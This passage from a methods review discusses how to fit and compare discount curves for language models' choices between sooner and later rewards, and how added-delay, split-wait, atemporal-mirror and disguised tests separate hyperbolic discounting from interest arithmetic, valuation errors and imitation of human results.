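The criteria can disagree even when two curves have the same number of parameters. *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) compares two two-parameter generalisations of the exponential. One is a hyperbola with an exponent, (1 + γt)^(−α/γ), where α is the initial discount rate rather than the curvature of utility. The other is the constant-sensitivity curve, exp(−(at)^b).

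Both curves can describe a discount rate that falls with delay, but the constant-sensitivity curve can also describe one that rises, when b is above 1. This makes it more flexible, though AIC and BIC penalise both curves equally.

Cueva first simulated choosers whose true curve was known, with ten delays and random noise in each valuation. When the chooser was hyperbolic, AIC and BIC identified the right curve in 62% of 1,000 data sets, cross-validation in 58%, and MDL in more than 99%. When the chooser had constant sensitivity and a rising discount rate, MDL and cross-validation identified the right curve in 90% of data sets, and AIC and BIC in more than 99%.

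Cueva then refitted an experiment with 67 people and six delays, from three months to four years. The two generalised curves were almost indistinguishable on a graph:

| Curve | Log-likelihood | Complexity C | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 50.21 | 6.03 | −44.18 |
| Hyperbola with exponent | 53.85 | 7.31 | −46.54 |
| Constant sensitivity | 54.15 | 8.25 | −45.90 |

Constant sensitivity came first by AIC, BIC and cross-validation, but the hyperbola came first by MDL. The difference in fit between them is tiny, since the data are only 1.35 times more probable under constant sensitivity than under the hyperbola. Even the exponential is only 1.9 BIC points behind the best curve, which the rule of thumb counts as weak evidence against it.

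The analysis also fits one curve to all 67 people, treating differences between them as noise. The least-squares curve then tracks the average value at each delay, and averaging exponential curves in this way can produce a hyperbola. The result describes the group but doesn't show whether most individuals had falling discount rates.

The best-fitting curve can differ from person to person. Tee and Taylor (2020), in *A Quantized Representation of Intertemporal Choice in the Brain*, reanalysed 204 choices from each of 20 people, who chose between $40 now and $41 to $100 after 1 to 327 days. They used discount curves that fall in steps, reasoning that someone may treat 16 days and 17 days as the same wait. A stepwise exponential fitted 13 people best and a stepwise hyperbola fitted the other seven, according to both AIC and BIC.

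Tee and Taylor also simulated choosers with smooth curves. The fitting procedure often assigned them 32 or 64 steps, so it can produce steps that aren't there. Tee and Taylor argue that this doesn't explain their results, because the participants' fitted steps were distributed significantly differently. But the simulations tested only the number of steps, not whether the procedure could mistake an exponential chooser for a hyperbolic one, so the 13–7 split is less secure than the agreement between AIC and BIC suggests.

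The task can also affect which curve fits best. In the experiment in *Humans Can Adopt Optimal Discounting Strategy under Real-Time Constraints*, exponential discounting earned the most money, and 14 of 20 people discounted purely exponentially. Their curves may reflect a good strategy for that task more than a general attitude to waiting. A prompt that tells a language model to maximise its earnings could have a similar effect.

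### A fitting procedure for language models

A researcher should first estimate a separate multiplier for each combination of wording, delay and immediate sum, and mark the capped points. The researcher can then pool the multipliers using medians or geometric means. A difference in curves between wordings is itself a finding, and a pooled curve would hide it.

The candidates should include the exponential, the hyperbola, the quasi-hyperbolic curve and a hyperbola with an exponent, which allows for curved utility. Constant sensitivity is also worth including, because none of the other curves can describe a discount rate that rises with delay. *An open dataset of Chinese duration expressions* fits all of these and three more. One of the extra curves, a weighted average of two exponentials, would suit a model that switches between patient and impatient answers.

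Some indirect evidence supports adding the exponent to the hyperbola. *Time in the Residual Stream* (Gupta and Shenk, 2026) found that seven language models represent time horizons internally on an approximately logarithmic scale. If a chooser discounted exponentially in ln(1 + at) instead of the delay t, the discount function would be exp(−s·ln(1 + at)) = (1 + at)^(−s), which is a hyperbola with an exponent. But the study measured internal representations, not choices about money, so its result is a reason to test this curve but not to expect it to fit best.

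The next step is to fit each curve without the longest delays and then predict the multipliers at those delays, where the predictions can be far apart. In the first example, they were $3,200 and $600 for five years. Holding out a six-month delay would be a much weaker test, since both curves have to pass close to the same value there. Holding out random answers isn't enough either, because the training data would still contain other answers to the same questions. Holding out whole wordings instead tests whether the curve applies to prompts that the researcher didn't use to fit it.

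Before interpreting the winner, the researcher should simulate exponential and hyperbolic choosers and put their answers through the same grid, cap, pooling and score. This shows how often the procedure identifies the right curve. For the hyperbolic chooser with k = 0.01, take a standard error of 10% on each multiplier and a least-squares fit to ln M:

- With delays of 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, the hyperbola fits better about half the time, so the experiment is no better than a coin toss. Nine times as many answers make almost no difference.
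- With delays of 12, 24, 60 and 120 months, it fits better about 67% of the time. Nine times as many answers raise this to about 91%.

A researcher can run these simulations before paying for any answers from a model, and change the delays if the success rate is too low.

The last step is to bootstrap a confidence interval for the difference in fit. Each resample should draw wordings with replacement and keep all the answers and delays for each wording together.

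Resampling individual answers would make the interval too narrow. Suppose ln M has a standard deviation of 0.3 across eight wordings and a standard error of 0.1 within each. The standard error of the average ln M is then 0.035 if only the answers are resampled, but about 0.11 if the wordings are. Repeating the same eight wordings more times would barely reduce the 0.11, while using 32 wordings would halve it. If the interval for the difference in fit includes zero, we can't tell from the data which curve describes the model better.

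## Does a good hyperbolic fit mean that a model is time-inconsistent?

A good hyperbolic fit does not by itself show that a model is time-inconsistent. A time-inconsistent chooser plans to wait for a larger reward, then takes the smaller one when it becomes available. A discount curve describes choices collected on a single date, usually between money now and money later. We need two more assumptions to infer a change of plan from the curve.

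One is that the chooser will use the same curve at the later date, with delays counted from that date. Suppose that on 1 January 2027 a person's answers follow a hyperbola with k = 1 per year. She values $100 due on 1 January 2028 at $50 and $160 due on 1 January 2029 at $53, so she plans to wait for the $160. If she uses the same hyperbola on 1 January 2028, the $160 is worth only $80 to her and she takes the $100. But she could give the same answers in January 2027 because she expects high inflation in 2027 and less in 2028. In that case the $160 is worth $107 to her in January 2028, and she sticks to her plan.

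This assumption is fairly safe for a language model. If the prompt contains no date and no record of earlier choices, the model will receive the same text a year later and choose each option with the same probability. Software that adds the date or a memory of past conversations could change this.

The other assumption is that the chooser compares two delayed payments using the curve measured from today. *Utility Engineering* always made one of the rewards immediate, so its close hyperbolic fit for GPT-4o doesn't test this assumption.

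### Adding the same delay to both rewards

An added-delay test checks the second assumption directly. A researcher asks a model to choose between two rewards on different dates, then delays both by the same amount and asks again. A model that discounts exponentially at a single rate makes the same choice both times.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, offered models $100 today or $110 tomorrow, then $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days. Both questions were in one prompt, with an instruction to treat them separately, and each model answered 100 times at temperature 0.5. The typical human reversal is to take the $100 today but wait for the $110 when both payments are a month away. The four largest models gave these results:

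| Model | Consistent choices | Human-like reversal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7% | 93% |

These models came out in 2023 and 2024, and newer ones have replaced them all.

The reversals can't come from a habit of choosing one letter, because the $100 was option A in both questions. A model with that habit would look consistent, so GPT-4's result is harder to interpret.

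A hyperbola can explain the reversals only if it is extremely steep. Choosing $100 today over $110 tomorrow requires a k above 0.10 per day, which makes $1,000 in 30 days worth less than $250 now. A quasi-hyperbolic chooser could show the same reversals with a β just below 0.91 and almost no long-run discounting.

GPT-4's consistency doesn't show that it discounts exponentially. Ross and colleagues found that a hyperbola explained 99% of the variation in GPT-4's immediate equivalents, and both results can be right, because most hyperbolic choosers would wait for the $110 in both questions. For example, a hyperbolic chooser with k = 0.176 per month would want 180% more money to wait from month 1 to month 13, which is close to the annual rate that Goli and Singh estimated for GPT-4. To delay $100 by a day, this chooser would want $100.58 if the wait started today and $100.49 if it started on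 day 30, so only an offer between those two sums would produce a reversal.

If the payments are 12 months apart and the added delay is also 12 months, the range runs from $168 to $311. A researcher should therefore estimate a model's curve first, then pick dates that make this range wide and set the offer near its middle.

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, ran an added-delay test on 20 models in 200 business scenarios, with five tests per scenario. Each model chose between a small immediate reward and a larger one a little later, then made a similar choice with both rewards far in the future. The two choices were in separate prompts, and the model could reason before answering on a seven-point scale. The researchers reversed the order of the options in a random half of the tests.

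They scored each model from −1 to 1. A positive score meant that the model shifted towards waiting when both rewards were distant. The average was 0.24. GPT-4o scored 0.22, Claude 3 Haiku 0.25 and Llama 3.1 405B 0.38. The highest score was 0.80, for Microsoft's small Phi-3.5, and the lowest was 0.00, for Llama 3.2 1B. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

In its most common form, the score is the change between the two answers divided by the larger one. It is not the share of choices that reversed. A move from 7 to 6 on the scale gives a score of 0.14, even though both answers favour the same option. An average of 0.24 could come from small shifts in nearly every test or from complete reversals in about 28% of them.

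Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was tested in both studies, reversed its preference every time with $100 and $110 but scored only 0.15 across the business scenarios. Evidently, a reversal on one pair of amounts does not reliably predict how a model will choose elsewhere.

### Can a fitted curve predict where people reverse?

If a hyperbola describes someone's time preferences, it should predict the delays at which their choices reverse. *In Search of the Preference Reversal Zone* tested this with people. Participants first answered 160 questions that measured how they discounted £820 and £1,000 over delays of up to two years. The researchers fitted a hyperbola and an exponential to each person's answers, with a separate rate for each sum. They then used each curve to predict delays at which the person would choose the £1,000 when both payments were distant but the £820 when it was immediate.

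Very few of the 107 participants reversed their choice at those delays, and most took the £820 both times. The curves were much more accurate on pairs where they predicted that a person would always take the larger sum or always the smaller one.

Extrapolation is a likely reason for the failure. The delays averaged 4.3 months in the first stage and 54.4 months in the second, and people were more impatient at the long delays than either curve predicted. They may well have reversed at shorter delays that the study didn't test. A researcher working with a language model can avoid extrapolating by fitting the curve to delays as long as those in the reversal test.

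The study also describes a 2010 experiment in which Kable and Glimcher added 60 days to the delay before both payments. Most people's choices stayed the same where the hyperbola predicted a reversal. The choices that did change were as likely to go in the opposite direction as in the predicted one.

An exponential chooser can also reverse its preference if it discounts smaller sums faster than larger ones. Delaying both payments equally then reduces the value of the £820 by a larger proportion than that of the £1,000, so the chooser can come to prefer the £1,000. A reversal as the rewards approach is time-inconsistent whatever causes it, but it does not prove that the discount curve is hyperbolic.

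### Interest calculations

A model can produce a perfect hyperbola by calculating simple interest, which is interest on the original sum only. At an annual rate i, $100 grows to $100 × (1 + it) after t years. If the model names that amount as equivalent to $100 now, then

M(t) = 1 + it, so 1/M(t) = 1/(1 + it).

This is a hyperbola with k = i. Compound interest, which also pays interest on earlier interest, gives M(t) = (1 + i)^t, so 1/M(t) = exp(−t·ln(1 + i)), which is an exponential. The shape of the curve would then depend on which formula the model used.

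In *Artificial Finance*, models treated various sums paid in ten years as equal to $100 today, and some of those sums look like interest calculations. The lowest median answer was $150, which matches 5% simple interest. The middle one was $259, which matches 10% compound interest, and the highest was $310, which is within a dollar of 12% compound interest. The $150 could just be a round number, but $259 is an odd sum to reach without calculating.

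Adding the same delay to both payments can separate simple interest from hyperbolic discounting. Suppose a model applies 5% simple interest per year, counted from the date of the sooner payment. It requires $150 in ten years to give up $100 now, and also $150 in 20 years to give up $100 in ten, so the added delay never reverses its choices. A hyperbolic chooser with k = 0.05 per year also requires $150 for the first wait, but only $133 for the second.

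Splitting a long wait into two shorter ones is another useful test. The model that uses simple interest treats $100 now as equal to $150 in ten years, and $150 in ten years as equal to $225 in 20. But when it compares now with 20 years directly, it treats $100 now as equal to only $200. This pattern, in which a wait is discounted more when it is split, is called subadditivity. No discount function can produce it if value is proportional to money, because both routes would then give the same answer.

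However, if the model uses the simple-interest formula to convert both payments into today's money, it requires $133 for the second wait, as the hyperbolic chooser does, and its choices reverse in the same way. The arithmetic then causes the time inconsistency, and the round interest rate would be the only sign of this.

In *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) found a less obvious link between arithmetic and hyperbolic curves. They trained a small model with about 10 million parameters on a million equations, such as 0.8 × 1 + 0.8² × 10 = 7.2. The training data contained no ordinary text or human choices.

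Zhu and colleagues then gave the model the discounted-value calculations for options from two human experiments, using an annual discount factor of 0.85. They fed its embeddings, the lists of numbers by which it represents its input internally, into a regression that predicted how often people chose each option. The table shows the share of variation in human choices that this and other methods explained:

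| Method | 2020 data | 2023 data |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic model | 67.8% | 95.5% |
| Same model, trained on answers with random signs | 60.7% | 80.1% |
| Same model, untrained | 10.8% | 21.1% |
| Hyperbola fitted to the human choices | 53.4% | 36.1% |
| Choice probabilities from Llama 3 70B | 4.0% | 3.0% |

The comparison with the hyperbola is uneven because the regression can weight hundreds of internal values to fit the human data, while the hyperbola has only one discount parameter. Correct arithmetic also seems to matter less than the main result suggests. A network trained on answers with random signs still explained 60.7% and 80.1% of the variation, so much of the predictive power must come from how the network represents numbers.

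In the most relevant result, Zhu and colleagues took the discount factors from 0.99⁰ to 0.99³⁰, which decline exponentially, and reduced their embeddings to one dimension. The resulting values roughly followed a hyperbola with k = 0.08, because the model represented distant times as more alike than near ones.

This result shows that learning arithmetic can be enough to produce a hyperbolic shape. It is not time inconsistency, because the model never chose between rewards. The mechanism may matter less in large language models, since Llama 3's embeddings showed less of this distortion.

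### Hyperbolic errors without any delay

People produce hyperbolic curves even when nothing is delayed. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) asked 500 people two kinds of question: ordinary choices between money sooner and money later, and "atemporal mirrors", which replaced each month of delay with a 4% cut. Instead of valuing $50 in 12 months, for example, a participant valued $50 cut by 4% 12 times and paid immediately.

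The mirror questions have correct answers, which follow an exponential curve. $50 is worth $48.00 after one cut, $30.63 after 12 and $4.32 after 60. People undervalued sums with few cuts and overvalued sums with many, which is the same pattern as high impatience over short delays and low impatience over long ones.

In the questions about real delays, the annual discount rate implied by people's answers fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year. In the mirror questions it fell by 4.8 points, 86% as much. Enke and colleagues fitted a quasi-hyperbolic curve to the mirror answers and estimated δ = 0.96, which is correct, and β = 0.85. In an ordinary experiment, a researcher would interpret that β as clear present bias.

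Other results support a shared cause for the two tasks, which the similar group curve doesn't prove by itself. People who undervalued a sum in the mirror task also tended to undervalue the matching delayed payment, with a correlation of 0.34. In a separate experiment on delayed money, impatience declined only 10% as strongly in answers that people felt sure of and repeated consistently as in the others. In another, the curve became more hyperbolic when the researchers wrote the sums or dates as algebraic expressions and set a 25-second limit.

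These errors did not produce the usual reversals. Delaying both payments by the same four to six months lowered the implied annual rate by 4.2 percentage points in the questions about real delays, as present bias predicts, but the equivalent change in the mirror questions raised it by 3.8 points. The errors make people respond too little to the length of a wait, and an added-delay test doesn't change the wait between the two payments. Enke and colleagues therefore recommend added-delay tests over estimating β from the shape of the curve.

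A researcher could give a language model the same two tasks. It would choose between $30 now and $50 in 12 months, then between $30 now and $50 after 12 cuts of 4%, and so on for other sums and numbers of steps. The answer format should be the same in both tasks:

- If the model's answers are similarly hyperbolic in both tasks, errors in valuation probably explain much of its discount curve.
- If its answers are exponential in the mirror task and hyperbolic in the delay task, errors in repeated discounting can't be the explanation.
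- If the hyperbola disappears from both tasks when the model reasons first, the one-letter answers were probably rough approximations.

Current models can easily calculate 0.96¹² when they reason, so calculation errors are a more plausible explanation when they answer without reasoning. The test would need to include both modes, because a correct calculation with reasoning is weak evidence that a model's quick answers are free of such errors.

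### Copying the human pattern

The training data of large language models include decades of research on hyperbolic discounting. A model might therefore reproduce the human result when a prompt resembles a known experiment. Zhu and colleagues raise a similar concern about using language models to study human thinking, because the training data may contain the test questions. Bini and colleagues took their example of $100 and $110 from a well-known 2002 review of time discounting. When Mazyaki and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model to explain its answer, its output described the answer as an estimate of what a person would choose.

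Describing a bias to a model can also make the bias stronger. Bini and colleagues asked models questions about risk and told them to act as rational investors. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings on human biases to the prompt lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points and raised the share of human-like answers by about 20. This shows that models can copy a pattern described in the prompt. It is weaker evidence that they copy patterns from their training data, and it doesn't involve delays.

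However, the models in *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* discounted exponentially, even though they shared several human patterns.

An added-delay test can't distinguish imitation from other causes of time inconsistency, because a model that imitates well will also reproduce the reversals. Disguising the experiment is more informative. Instead of offering $100 today or $110 tomorrow, the prompt could offer a farm 340 litres of water today or 374 tomorrow, with a second version that moves both dates 30 days later. If the reversals came from recognising the experiment, they should become less common. A model that really weighs immediate rewards more heavily should still reverse its choices, although its discount rate for water may differ from its rate for money.

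Researchers could also ask the model to predict what most people would choose. If it is imitating people, its own choices should match its predictions even where those predictions are wrong. Controlling the training data, as Zhu and colleagues did with their small model, would give stronger evidence but require far more resources. With fewer resources, researchers could train an existing model further on invented studies in which people become less patient as rewards move further away, then check whether its choices shift towards the same pattern.

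A model that reverses its preferences because it imitates people is still time-inconsistent in the situations where it does so. Knowing the cause helps predict its behaviour elsewhere. If the reversals depend on recognising a famous example, they may not appear when the model manages a budget or plans a project.

### Which results would separate the explanations?

Each explanation predicts a different combination of results:

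| Cause of the hyperbolic curve | Same delay added to both rewards | Long wait split in two | Repeated cuts, no delay | Disguised experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic discounting | Choices reverse | Same total | Exponential | Still hyperbolic |
| Simple interest from the sooner date | No reversal | Subadditive | Exponential | Still hyperbolic |
| Valuation errors | No reversal, or the opposite one | Subadditive | Hyperbolic | Still hyperbolic |
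| Imitation of people | Choices reverse | Subadditive, if the copy is accurate | Exponential, if not recognised | Less hyperbolic |

Averaging exponential curves over several prompts can also create a hyperbola, but choices should then stay consistent under each individual prompt.

The reversals in Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B are evidence against valuation errors and simple interest counted from the sooner date. They are consistent with both real present bias and imitation, and imitation is hard to dismiss because the test used a textbook example. Gemini 1.5 Pro's much weaker result in the business scenarios would be expected if the model were imitating, but the two studies also differed in their rewards, dates and answer formats.

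The evidence on GPT-4o is less clear. Its choices closely fitted a hyperbola when $1,000 was available immediately, and its score of 0.22 in the business scenarios suggests a moderate shift towards waiting when both rewards were distant. But that score combines reversals of preference with small changes in preference strength, so we can't tell how often GPT-4o would have abandoned a plan to wait.
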